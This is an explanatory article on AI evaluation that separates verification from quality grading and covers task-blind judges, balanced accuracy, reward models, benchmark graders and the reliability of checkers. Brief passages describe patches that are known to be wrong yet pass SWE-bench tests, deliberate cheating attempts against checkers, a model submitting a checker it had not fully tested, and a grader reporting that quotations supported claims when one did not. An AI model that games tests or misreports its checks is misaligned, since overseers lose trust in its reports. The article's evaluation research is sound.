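# Verification and quality grading in AI evaluation, and what blinding an evaluator does to its scores

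## Two questions an evaluator can answer: is it correct, and is it good?

In an evaluation, an AI system receives a task (a question or instructions), and an evaluator judges its output. The evaluator can be a person, a short program or another AI model. Developers run evaluations to compare models, to catch faults before release and, increasingly, to produce scores for training the next model.

Verification checks whether a conclusion is correct, against the task, a source, a known answer or a test. Quality grading scores how well an output meets a stated standard, such as clarity or completeness. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic guide for engineers, systems that write code are usually evaluated both ways. Unit tests, which are small programs, check correctness by running the code and comparing the result with the expected one, and a language model grades the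 code's quality against a list of criteria. Good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other, since code that passes every test can still be hard to maintain.

A unit test, which checks correctness, is easy to tell apart from a style review, which judges quality. The two tasks are easier to confuse when a language model does both, because "Is this answer right?" and "How good is this answer?" differ by a few words in a prompt, and real graders often mix them. The field also hasn't settled its vocabulary. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments on a draft guide, including on which terms the field should standardise.

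### The price of ten pens

Take this task: pens cost £3 each, with 20% off orders of more than ten; what do ten pens cost?

Suppose a system produces this output: "Ten pens qualify for the discount. 10 × 3 = 30, and 30 × 0.8 = 24, so they cost £24."

The correct answer is £30. "More than ten" starts at eleven, so the discount does not apply. The only error is in the first sentence, and the arithmetic after it is correct.

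An evaluator that sees the task and the output can catch this error by comparing "more than ten" in the task with "ten" in the output, though it may still miss it, as a hurried reader would. An evaluator that sees only the output reads that ten pens qualify for a discount, and nothing else in the text contradicts that. Since the sums are right and the prose is clear, a favourable verdict is reasonable.

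A more capable evaluator would have the same problem. If a second shop's discount started at ten pens, a correct answer for that shop could be word for word the same as the wrong answer for the first. An evaluator that sees only the text has to judge both answers the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, make the general point with a result from information theory, that no processing of an input can recover a distinction the input does not contain. They add that the evaluator's existing knowledge of the world can partly make up for this. That knowledge might expose a wrong date for a famous battle, but it doesn't include the discount policy of an imaginary pen shop.

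A task-blind evaluator sees the output but not the task. It can still grade some kinds of quality. If the standard is clear prose and visible working, the £24 answer deserves a high mark even though it is wrong, and an evaluator that sees the task should give it much the same mark. It is a mistake to read that mark as evidence that the price is right.

That is a failure of validity, the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses the fuller term "construct validity" and tells evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they want to measure. Validity therefore belongs to a score together with a use of it. Nine out of ten for the pens answer could be valid as a measure of clarity and worthless as a measure of correctness. (Hiding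 the task can also change the scores themselves.)

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the two jobs differently. It separates "objective" judgment, which compares a response with a known correct answer, from "subjective" judgment, which scores or ranks responses without one. This sorts evaluators by whether they have an answer key, and it counts the search for errors in individual reasoning steps as subjective. But whether ten is more than ten, for example, is an objective question even without a key. It is safer to sort evaluators by the question they have to answer, and to consider separately what information they have to answer it with.

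### What an evaluator may be shown

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes an evaluation as a function of four inputs: the item to evaluate, the type of evaluation (scoring one item, comparing two or ranking several), the criteria, and optional references. The formula has no separate place for the task or for the documents behind an answer, though whether an evaluator can see an error often depends on them. A more detailed list of inputs has seven entries.

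- The output alone lets an evaluator check what the text carries within itself: grammar, clarity, internal contradictions, and sums such as 30 × 0.8.
- The task lets it check whether the output answers the question and respects its conditions, here the condition "more than ten".
- Source material, meaning the documents or data that the output had to respect, lets it check whether the claims in the output have support. If the shop kept its prices and discounts in a separate file, that file would be source material.
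- A reference answer, one that the designers know or assume to be correct, lets it check the conclusion by comparison, without solving the task: £24 is not £30.
- A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring, lets it check the output against the designers' standard instead of its own taste. One criterion might be "shows the calculation".
- The author's reasoning lets it check whether valid steps lead to the conclusion and, if not, where the first bad step is.
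- The author's identity lets it check facts about the author, for instance whether a model is marking its own work. It has no bearing on what ten pens cost.

Source material matters most when the output is modest and sensible. Kumar and colleagues give a real example from a collection of answers in which human annotators had marked the errors. Someone asked for the average cost of adding a second storey to a house. The system found three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A language model that read only the reply found nothing wrong in three independent runs, understandably, since a careful system should decline to guess when information is missing. When the same model also had the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

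An evaluator that sees the author's reasoning can find a different kind of fault. Suppose the output had read, "The discount starts at twenty pens, so ten cost £30." The price is right but the stated reason is false, and an evaluator that compares only the final figure with a reference answer will pass it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a reasoning error, about one in six. That figure is less certain than it looks, because the lead author had to settle the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases, but it is well above zero.

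The definition of a reference answer includes the words "or assume" because official answers can be wrong. In the same project, Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from a well-known benchmark and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. An evaluator that grades against such a key will consistently reject correct answers to those questions.

Blinding means withholding a specific piece of information from an evaluator, so the term is useful only when that piece is named. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists scored transcripts without knowing which model or experimental condition produced them, but they graded every transcript against a clinical answer key. In Yeadon and colleagues' "blind" condition, the evaluator had the problem and the whole solution and lacked only the reference answer. Kumar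 and colleagues' "blind judge" lacked the source material, or in some cases the task itself. A reader who knows only that an evaluation was "blind" can't tell which of these was withheld. An evaluator can detect the error in the pens answer just as easily without the author's name, but can't detect it without the task.

### Misses, false alarms and balanced accuracy

An evaluator that looks for faults can make two kinds of error. A miss is a faulty output, or a fault in it, that the evaluator lets pass, such as the £24 answer with a tick beside it. A false alarm is correct material that the evaluator marks as faulty. An evaluator could avoid every miss by flagging everything, or every false alarm by flagging nothing, so either rate means very little without the other.

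Kumar and colleagues supply an instructive case. They gave a language model sentences from news summaries, without the articles behind them, and asked it to find factual errors. Human labels marked 320 of the sentences as faulty and 312 as correct. The model flagged 93% of the faulty sentences, which sounds excellent. It also flagged 80% of the correct ones. In counts, rounded from those percentages:

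| | Flagged as faulty | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences | 298 | 22 (misses) | 320 |
| Correct sentences | 250 (false alarms) | 62 | 312 |

Balanced accuracy puts both rows into one number. It is the mean of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of correct items left alone:

(298/320 + 62/312) / 2 = (0.93 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.565

Chance is 0.5 because an evaluator that ignores the text and flags a random 80% of items will catch 80% of the faults and leave 20% of the correct items unflagged, and the mean of those two rates is 0.5. The same holds for any other flagging rate. The fair comparison for the model's 93% is therefore the 80% that random flagging would have caught at the same rate, so reading the sentences improved the result by 13 percentage points.

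A flag was therefore weak evidence that a sentence was faulty. Of the 548 sentences the model flagged, 298 (54%) were faulty, compared with 51% of all sentences in the set. A stricter method of matching the model's complaints to sentences changed its balanced accuracy only slightly, to 0.574. The same model reached 0.769 with the original matching method when it could see the article.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can look respectable for a useless evaluator when faulty and correct items are unequal in number. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) gives an example with two faulty drafts for every correct one. An evaluator that always agreed that the draft was faulty would be right on 20 items out of 30, or 67%. Its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0) / 2, or 50%, which is chance.

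Balanced accuracy has a limitation too, because it weights the two error rates equally and does not show whether an evaluator is too strict or too lenient. Anyone acting on an evaluator's verdicts therefore needs both error rates as well as their average. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a language model and human raters marked the same answers. Both called 61.2% of them correct and 27.1% incorrect. The model accepted a further 0.9% that the humans rejected, and rejected 10.8% that the humans accepted. If the human verdicts are taken as the truth, the model accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones. Its balanced accuracy was roughly 0.91, which is good, even though it was clearly stricter than the humans. Some of the answers it rejected were factually consistent but short on detail, so it was judging completeness as well as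 correctness.

The term "false positive" is best avoided here, since the literature uses it in two opposite senses. Kumar and colleagues count "faulty" as the positive finding, so for them a false positive is a correct sentence that the evaluator flags. *Beyond Case Law* counts "correct" as the positive finding, so there it is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. A reader who applies one paper's definition to the other's false positive rate will misread which error it measures.

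### Judges and reward models

A judge is a language model that serves as an evaluator. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines the practice as using such models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. This definition covers both verification and quality grading, so readers can't tell which one a model performs just because it is called a judge.

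A reward model gives an output a numerical score that developers use to select among outputs or to train other models. It too can check correctness or grade quality. Liu and colleagues built a small model that reads a question, a reference answer and a response, and labels the response correct, incorrect or invalid. They use it to mark benchmark results and also as a reward model in training. Mistakes do more harm in training. A judge that passes the £24 answer in a benchmark makes one score wrong, whereas a reward model that passes it makes the model being trained more likely to misread conditions in the same way.

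Models have taken over much of this work mainly because of volume. Kumar and colleagues point out that the human-annotated collections they used took experts considerable effort and cover a few thousand outputs, which a deployed system can produce in seconds. Simple programs are faster and cheaper than models and give the same verdict every time, but Anthropic notes that they are brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. For example, a program that looks for "£30" will reject "thirty pounds". A model judge will usually accept it and can also grade an essay, but its verdicts may vary from run to run.

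The standard safeguard is to compare an automated judge with people. NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and warns that automating can itself shift an evaluation towards whatever a machine scores easily. But if the human checkers also see only the output, they will find clear prose and correct sums, agree with the judge, and wrongly certify it as reliable.

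## Telling from the design which role a step plays

Most evaluation steps are written down as a prompt, a scoring script, a box in a pipeline diagram, or a template that software fills in for each output. You can usually tell whether a step verifies or grades quality by asking four questions about this material in order.

1. What does the step receive? For a template, this means listing every blank and finding out what fills it.
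2. What does it compare the output with?
3. What form does its verdict take: a yes or no, a label, a number, a written comment?
4. What happens to the verdict afterwards?

A step verifies if it compares the output with something that settles what is correct, and grades quality if it compares the output with a standard for good work. When the wording leaves this unclear, the test is whether a wrong conclusion could still get full marks from an evaluator that follows its instructions perfectly. In the pens example, the wrong answer of £24 satisfies the criterion "states a total price", so that criterion grades quality (here, completeness). The same answer fails the criterion "gives the total as £30", so that criterion verifies.

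A step's inputs show which comparisons it can make, but it may receive a document and never compare the output with it. A pass/fail verdict can come from verification, since answers are usually right or wrong, or from quality grading, since "Is the tone friendly?" also takes a yes or no.

Names are no more reliable a guide to the role. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a paper on weighting the lines of a rubric, includes a prompt for a "verifier". The model is given the user's request, the response and one criterion, and must return 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) has prompts with the same inputs and the same 1-or-0 verdict, but calls the model a "criterion checker" in one version and a "binary rubric judge" in another. Under any of these names, the criterion could be "gives the total as £30" or "uses a friendly tone",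 so a reader has to look at the criteria to tell which role the model plays.

### A grader with an answer key

SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, print the whole prompt for its language-model grader. The prompt has blanks for the question, a "gold target" (the reference answer) and the predicted answer. The paper's main text mentions only the two answers as inputs, so the template is the better guide to what the grader sees.

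The grader compares the predicted answer with the gold target, and its prompt has no instruction to work out the answer independently. It needs the question to determine how much of the gold target matters. For the question of which city OpenAI has its headquarters in, the gold target is "San Francisco, California", but "San Francisco" is enough. Liu and colleagues describe a mathematical case where the question matters more. If the task is to simplify an expression, an unsimplified formula is wrong even if it is mathematically equal to the reference answer.

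The grader labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues compute two main percentages from these labels, and choosing one over the other can reverse the ranking of two models. Among the 2024 models they tested, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-4o got 38.0% right and Claude 44.5%, because Claude declined far more often. The grader is verifying in both cases, but a model can raise the first percentage by knowing more and the second by not guessing.

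The grader in *Cortex* (2026) still uses this design, with the same three inputs and equivalent labels. However, it counts incomplete answers as "incorrect", whereas Wei and colleagues count an answer as "not attempted" if it omits part of the gold target without contradicting it. Scores from the two graders are therefore not quite comparable, even though both verify against the same kind of key.

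### A grader that never reads the task

SWE-bench is a benchmark for systems that write code. Each task is a problem report from a real software project, and the output is a patch, a change to the project's code. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the researchers submit the patch and a task identifier to an evaluation service, which runs two groups of tests. One group must change from failing to passing, which shows that the patch fixed the defect, and the other must keep passing, which shows that it broke nothing else. A partial fix counts as a failure.

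The service can verify a fix without reading the problem report because the tests specify in code what a correct fix must do. A task-blind evaluator can verify when someone has already translated the relevant part of the task into a test or a reference answer.

SWE-bench also shows that a list of a benchmark's materials isn't enough to tell what it measures. According to *UTBoost* (2025), each task comes with tests and a "gold patch", both from human developers. The score depends on the tests, so a patch that looks nothing like the gold one can pass. A reader who saw only the contents of the dataset might think the benchmark measures resemblance to the developers' fix.

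### Rubrics that contain facts

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) is a benchmark for systems that write long research reports. Experts wrote its 2,593 criteria, about 26 per task. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes one way to calculate the score. A language model decides whether the report satisfies each criterion, and the researchers divide the total weight of the satisfied criteria by the sum of all the positive weights. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so a report that satisfies them loses points. *ResearchRubrics* also proposes a three-level verdict that allows partial credit. Using three levels instead of two changes the score, but the model still compares the report with the criteria, so the step's role stays the same.

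Such a benchmark grades quality overall, but individual criteria may still verify parts of an answer. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from daily life and work, about 40% of the 4,014 criteria specify a number, an event or a named document, and expert annotators checked the factual requirements against authoritative sources. A criterion that gives the right value serves as a small reference answer, while one that only requires some value checks for completeness.

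Adding up a rubric's lines can rank a wrong answer above a right one, even when the evaluator has judged every line correctly. Suppose the pens rubric has three criteria: "gives the total as £30" (weight 4), "shows the calculation" (3) and "reads clearly" (3). The £24 answer scores 6 out of 10, while a badly phrased "£30" with no working scores 4. If the designer adds "applies a discount that the order does not qualify for" with a weight of −4, the £24 answer drops to 2 and the order reverses. Either way, the total is a quality score that includes a verification, and anyone who wants to know whether the price is right should read that line separately. *Dr.Credit* partly does this on one of its benchmarks, where it breaks the total down into factual and logical criteria.

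An "accuracy" row in a quality score deserves more suspicion than a line that states a fact to check, because the judge may have nothing to compare the output with. Without a task, source or reference answer, the judge can rely only on its general knowledge and how plausible the text seems.

### Having a reference is not the same as verifying

Liu and colleagues divide evaluation into objective and subjective according to whether the evaluator has an answer key. This division works well for SimpleQA but is less useful for DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of long reports. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that RACE, one of the benchmark's scoring methods, compares each report with an expert's reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it follows instructions. This is quality grading even though the evaluator has an expert's answer,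 because the reference is an example of good work.

Liu and colleagues are also inconsistent about the search for errors in reasoning steps. They count it as subjective judgment in one part of their literature review and call it "process verification" in another. The second name is correct by the comparison test.

Their division suits their purpose of matching answers against keys. They left proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers with unclear tolerances out of their test set. The division would be hardest to apply to these cases, and a reader facing an unfamiliar pipeline can't exclude them.

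### Inspect: the same scorer in either role

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) software for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Scorers* lists Inspect's built-in evaluators, which are called scorers. Several are short programs that compare the output with a "target" from the dataset. `includes` checks whether the target appears anywhere in the output, `match` checks whether it appears in a set position, and `math` checks whether two expressions are equivalent. Two others use a language model. `model_graded_fact` checks whether the output contains a stated fact, and `model_graded_qa` judges an answer by whatever guidance the target contains.

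Whether `model_graded_qa` verifies or grades quality depends on the dataset. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the template takes the question from the dataset's input field, the answer from the model under evaluation, and the "criterion" from the target field. In AISI's example, the criterion is that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France, so the scorer verifies. If a designer replaced it with "The answer should be polite and brief", the same code would grade quality and still return C for correct or I for incorrect. A custom template can also include other dataset fields, so the judge may be given a source document.

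One of AISI's own examples uses "correct" to describe how a response behaves. In this template for detecting sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, the judge sees the user's message and the response, and marks the response "correct" if it pushes back on misinformation or corrects it. The judge can see whether the response agrees with the user, but because the template has no target, it needs its own knowledge to tell whether the user was mistaken. The step therefore grades a kind of behaviour, but its verdict also depends on a factual check for which the designer has supplied no source.

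The `include_history` setting controls how much of the conversation the judge sees. It is off by default, and the judge then sees only the original input, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*. Suppose the system in the pens example first asks which shop the user means, and the user replies that the discount there starts at ten pens. The answer £24 is now correct, but a judge that sees only the opening request and the final answer could reasonably mark it wrong, which would be a false alarm. When the setting is on, the judge sees the whole exchange, including the system's earlier messages. Designers can also write a function that selects what to show. "The judge sees the task" is therefore too vague for a multi-turn evaluation, where the task may have changed along the way.

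The choice of judge model also affects how far to trust the verdict, though not which role the step plays. If the designer hasn't chosen one, Inspect by default uses the model under evaluation, which then judges its own work.

### Told to verify, with nothing to verify against

UK AISI warns that if a dataset has no target, a criterion blank in the template will be empty. The judge is then told to grade an answer against a missing criterion. It may rely on its own knowledge or a general impression instead, and the C or I it gives can look normal in the results. The `math` scorer is safer here because it raises an error when it has no usable reference answer.

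Programs can fail in the same way. Terminal-Bench tests AI systems on command-line tasks, and a script called a verifier checks the results. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that in one task, `overfull-hbox`, a broken setup left the verifier without the correct data for comparison, and it accepted outputs that the repaired verifier rejects. The pass rate across all the systems tested was 53.3% in the old version of the benchmark and 36.7% in the new one. A diagram of the old version would have shown the verifier with everything it needed, so for this part of the procedure it helps to inspect a filled-in prompt or a log from a real run as well as the template.

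### What Anthropic's Outcomes grader can see

In May 2026 Anthropic released Outcomes, a feature for its Managed Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as web search. The developer supplies a description of the work and a rubric. One agent, the writer, produces the work, and a grader checks it and sends it back for revision if necessary. Anthropic has described this process in the language of both quality grading and verification. The launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (Anthropic, 2026), presents Outcomes as a way to "define the quality bar". *Outcomes*, a tutorial by two Anthropic staff members, Nowicki and Bhat (2026), has the subtitle "agents that verify their own work".

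The grader receives the rubric and the finished work, which Anthropic calls the artifact. According to Nowicki and Bhat, it runs on the same model as the writer and has the same tools, so it can fetch and read a cited web page. It starts in its own context window instead of continuing the writer's text, and it can't see the writer's reasoning. A fresh grader rechecks the whole artifact after each revision.

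It is less certain whether the grader sees the original description. Nowicki and Bhat write that the writer reads the description and the grader reads the rubric, and that the grader opens with "nothing but the rubric and the artifact", which would make it task-blind. However, Anthropic's technical documentation, *Define outcomes*, lists a `failed` result for cases where the rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the description. Some part of the system must be able to detect that, but it needn't be a grader with access to the description. In the tutorial's example of a contradiction, the description requests a reply in the conversation and the rubric covers a file. A grader that had only the rubric would look for the file, find nothing and could report that the rubric doesn't apply.

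The documentation doesn't include the grader's own prompt, so it is safest to assume that the grader can't see the description and to put every condition it must check into the rubric. For the pens task, an answer of £24 would pass a rubric that required only a total price and visible working. The rubric would also need to state that the discount starts at eleven pens.

The grader's role changes from one line of the rubric to the next. The tutorial's task is a short business report on charging stations for electric cars. Part of the rubric is a checklist of seven topics, one of which requires a figure for the fees that electricity companies charge for peak demand. A false figure would satisfy this item, so the grader is only judging completeness. In another part, the grader must open every cited page, find the quoted words and decide whether they support the claim, which is verification against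 source material.

Some rubric lines could play either role. The documentation has a sample rubric for a financial model that estimates a company's value, and one line requires revenue data from the last five financial years. The line doesn't specify whether the grader should count five columns of figures or compare those figures with the company's accounts, and only the comparison would catch an invented number.

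On the fourth question, the verdict determines what the writer does next. If the grader finds a gap, its explanation goes back to the writer, for three rounds by default and at most twenty. If it finds none, work stops. Nowicki and Bhat point out that a grader that is too strict adds an extra round, while one that is too lenient ends the process with the faulty version still in place.

### The graders side by side

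| Grader | What it receives | What it compares the output with | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA grader | Question, reference answer, predicted answer | The reference answer | Verification |
| SWE-bench tests | Patch, task identifier | Tests of how the code should behave | Verification |
| ResearchRubrics judge | Report, weighted criteria | The criteria | Quality grading; lines that state a fact verify |
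| RACE in DeepResearch Bench | Report, expert's reference report | The expert's report, on four qualities | Quality grading |
| "Verifier" prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* | User's request, response, one criterion | The criterion | Depends on the criterion |
| Inspect, `model_graded_qa` | Original input, answer, criterion; the conversation if switched on | The criterion | Depends on the dataset |
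| Inspect, sycophancy example | User's message, response | A description of the behaviour, and the judge's own knowledge | Mixed |
| Outcomes grader | Rubric, artifact, tools; probably not the description | The rubric, and sources where the rubric requires them | Depends on the line |

### What reading alone cannot settle

A design shows what a step is supposed to compare, but the comparison may be poor. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from SWE-bench. The problem report described a charting library that mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to two columns of data. The test covered only the case where both columns had missing values, so a patch that failed when just one did could still pass. The step is still a verification by design, but finding this flaw took someone who understood the problem as well as the test.

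A language model may also fail to follow its instructions. For example, it may trust its own knowledge over the reference answer, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) investigates. The instructions can also conflict. The SimpleQA prompt requires numbers to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer, but one of its examples accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres. A later version of the benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), addresses this by writing an allowed range into the reference answer. With the original prompt, only a trial run would show whether the model follows the rule or the example.

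The tutorial for Outcomes contains a more awkward case. The grader's rubric requires it to reject any quotation that doesn't support the accompanying claim. In the final round, the grader reported that all six quotations supported their claims, and passed the work. One claim was that the charging company EVgo lost $126.7 million in 2024. The quotation for that claim, as Nowicki and Bhat print it, is the heading of a table in the company's accounts, with two dates and no loss figure. The figure may well be elsewhere on the cited page, but the grader was instructed to check the quotation itself.

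## Checking whether a conclusion is correct

An evaluator can verify an output in four main ways: run a program or test on it, compare it with a reference answer, compare each of its claims with source material, or derive the answer again and see whether the results match. In the pens task, if the output is pricing code, a test can call it with an order of ten and check that it returns £30. If the output is a figure, the evaluator can compare it with a stored answer of £30 or with the shop's price list. Without any of these, the evaluator can still work out the price from the task itself.

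The choice usually depends on what the designer already has, and it affects whether the evaluator's errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms.

### Running a program or a test

Executable checks suit outputs whose effects a computer can observe, such as code or a change to a database. The designer turns each condition a correct result must meet into a check. The evaluation then runs the output in a clean copy of its environment, applies the checks and records a pass or a fail. The hard part is writing checks that pass every correct solution and fail every wrong one.

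Checks accept wrong answers when they don't test for what is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, cites an experiment that gave a set of programming problems 80 times as many tests. Models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. In another study it cites, an automated attacker searched for loopholes in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, it found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Even formal proofs have this weakness. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language, certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so if someone translated the original problem wrongly, a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass.

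False alarms come from checks that demand more than the task does, and they are common when a language model writes the checks. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks, giving each model the instructions and environment that a solver would get. It then tested the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, which included correct solutions in several forms, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to cheat. The best model in the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.81. Every model had the same imbalance, with acceptance of valid solutions ranging from 21.1% to 70.2% and rejection of invalid ones from 79.2% to 96.3%.

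The high rejection rates are partly misleading, because some checkers failed every solution. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, such checkers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false alarms. One checker, for a banking task, had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that query, so the checker failed all nine. The model that wrote the checker had tested it on its own solution, which didn't include the query, but that test also ended in a fail because the model had used up its budget for running code. The model noted that its testing was incomplete and submitted the checker anyway.

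In a second case, Claude Opus 4.8 twice wrote a checker for the task of exchanging a customer's goods, using different agent software each time. In one run, it first carried out the exchange and recorded the correct final state, and its checker accepted all nine correct solutions. In the other, it relied on an exchange it had never successfully completed, and its checker accepted none. Yin and colleagues recommend confirming that a checker accepts one correct solution, and then that it accepts other solutions the task permits.

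Checks that come with published benchmarks need the same care. Before their experiment, Yin and colleagues audited the checkers that came with 267 candidate tasks and discarded 45 tasks for defects. In 35 of them, all from Terminal-Bench, the checker counted skipped tests as passes. One of their audit methods, which is easy to copy, was to disable or alter a single check and see whether any verdict changed. If none does, the test cases can't show whether that check works.

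### Comparing with a reference answer

When a task has one short, known answer, comparing the output with that answer is usually simpler than testing the output. The evaluator extracts the final answer from the output, puts it and the reference answer into the same form, and decides whether they are equivalent as answers to the question. This requires a correct answer key and a rule for what counts as equivalent. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string comparison for one set of factual questions, a program called Math-Verify for mathematics, and a language-model judge given the answer key for general knowledge.

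Programs that compare answers with an answer key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one in an unexpected form. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that such programs accepted were correct. The same programs rejected, on average, 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. Acceptance rates also depend on the settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematical checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Two teams could therefore report quite different scores for the same model on the same questions.

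Language-model judges tend to pass more wrong answers than programs do. Gupta and Joshi report that on 500 mathematics problems, a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. Some judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. There are exceptions, including a reward model that passed only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

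A sensible compromise is to let a program decide the clear cases and use a model for the rest. In *AutoVerifier* (2026), a model judges only when all the code modules abstain. In a training experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model reviewed only the answers that a program had rejected. The trained system improved by 2.6 to 2.8 points, and each step took 6% longer, but the researchers did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

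Developers can also train a model for this comparison. CompassVerifier, by Liu and colleagues, is the small answer-checking model described earlier, and it comes in three sizes. They measured it on a test set also called VerifierBench, which shares only its name with Yin and colleagues' benchmark. To build the training and test data, they began with over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models and discarded those on which three smaller models agreed. A larger model then judged the rest under several prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into the training pool. Human annotators labelled the responses still in dispute, which supplied most of the test set.

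| Checker | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion parameters | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 57.9% | 42.1% |

F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. The F1 column is more informative than the accuracy column here because roughly six in ten responses in the test set are wrong or invalid, so a checker that rejected everything would be about 60% accurate.

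These results come from deliberately difficult cases, so they overstate how often the checkers would err in ordinary use. CompassVerifier also had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection process as these cases. But it kept its lead on another group's difficult test set, with 89.7% accuracy against 81.8% for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3. The largest version of CompassVerifier was weakest in mathematics, with an F1 of 80.8%, compared with 94.8% for general knowledge. The general-purpose models had particular trouble with answers that were sequences of items, since the checker has to match every element. They were also poor at recognising invalid responses, such as ones that broke off early or repeated themselves.

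### When a reference answer misleads

A reference answer can also make an evaluator worse. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge different materials for two kinds of task. In HaluEval QA, each question has one correct answer, and the judge had to tell correct answers from invented ones. In FRANK, the set of news summaries from the earlier example of misses and false alarms, the reference was a human-written summary. The table gives balanced accuracy.

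| What the judge could see besides the output | Single-answer questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |
| Neither | 0.645 | 0.565 |

On the questions, showing the reference helped more than showing anything else. On the summaries, it was no better than showing nothing, and showing it alongside the article removed most of the article's benefit.

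Kumar and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a reference summary is only one of many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article reports that a factory will close in June with the loss of 400 jobs, and the reference summary mentions only the date. A new summary that mentions the 400 jobs is accurate, but a judge that compares it with the reference finds no support for the figure. The judge flagged 85% of correct sentences when given only the reference, 31% when given only the article, and 70% when given both. The researchers suggest that a judge with both texts relies on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article. They base this interpretation on the verdicts, which with both texts looked much more like those with the reference alone, but they did not directly measure which text the judge relied on.

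The reference's advantage on HaluEval QA comes partly from the fact that correct answers there repeat it, so the judge can approve them by matching the words. With the reference, the judge wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers. Wrong answers give a fairer comparison, and the judge caught 88.2% of them with the reference and 85.0% with the source. By these figures, about three quarters of the reference's lead over the source comes from approving correct answers, which is the easier part of the job. The HaluEval QA experiment was exploratory, though two repetitions gave almost the same results. The summary result comes from one dataset and one judge. Even so, the results fairly clearly favor showing a judge the reference if it fixes the one acceptable answer, and the source if many answers would be acceptable.

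### Comparing each claim with source material

For summaries, cited reports and answers drawn from search results, evaluators usually check one claim at a time. They split the output into separate claims, find the relevant source passage for each, and decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. They then flag every claim without support.

The evaluator needs the right documents, not just similar-looking ones. On one set of answers, Kumar and colleagues' judge raised 7.5 false alarms per faultless answer with the right source and 20.9 with a source for a different question. Even with the right source, the method isn't reliable. On 1,100 claims from eleven datasets, three judges with very different prices reached balanced accuracies between 0.775 and 0.795 with the document. The false-alarm rate was 15%, which implies that the judge missed between a quarter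 and a third of the unsupported claims.

Length is one cause of misses. When the judge checked summaries of long documents against the source, its balanced accuracy was only 0.700, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that it couldn't use a source that long. Checking claims one by one also can't reveal an omission. The price list supports the claim "The shop gives 20% off", but the claim leaves out a condition that a customer with ten pens needs to know. A claim that accurately repeats an error in the source will also pass.

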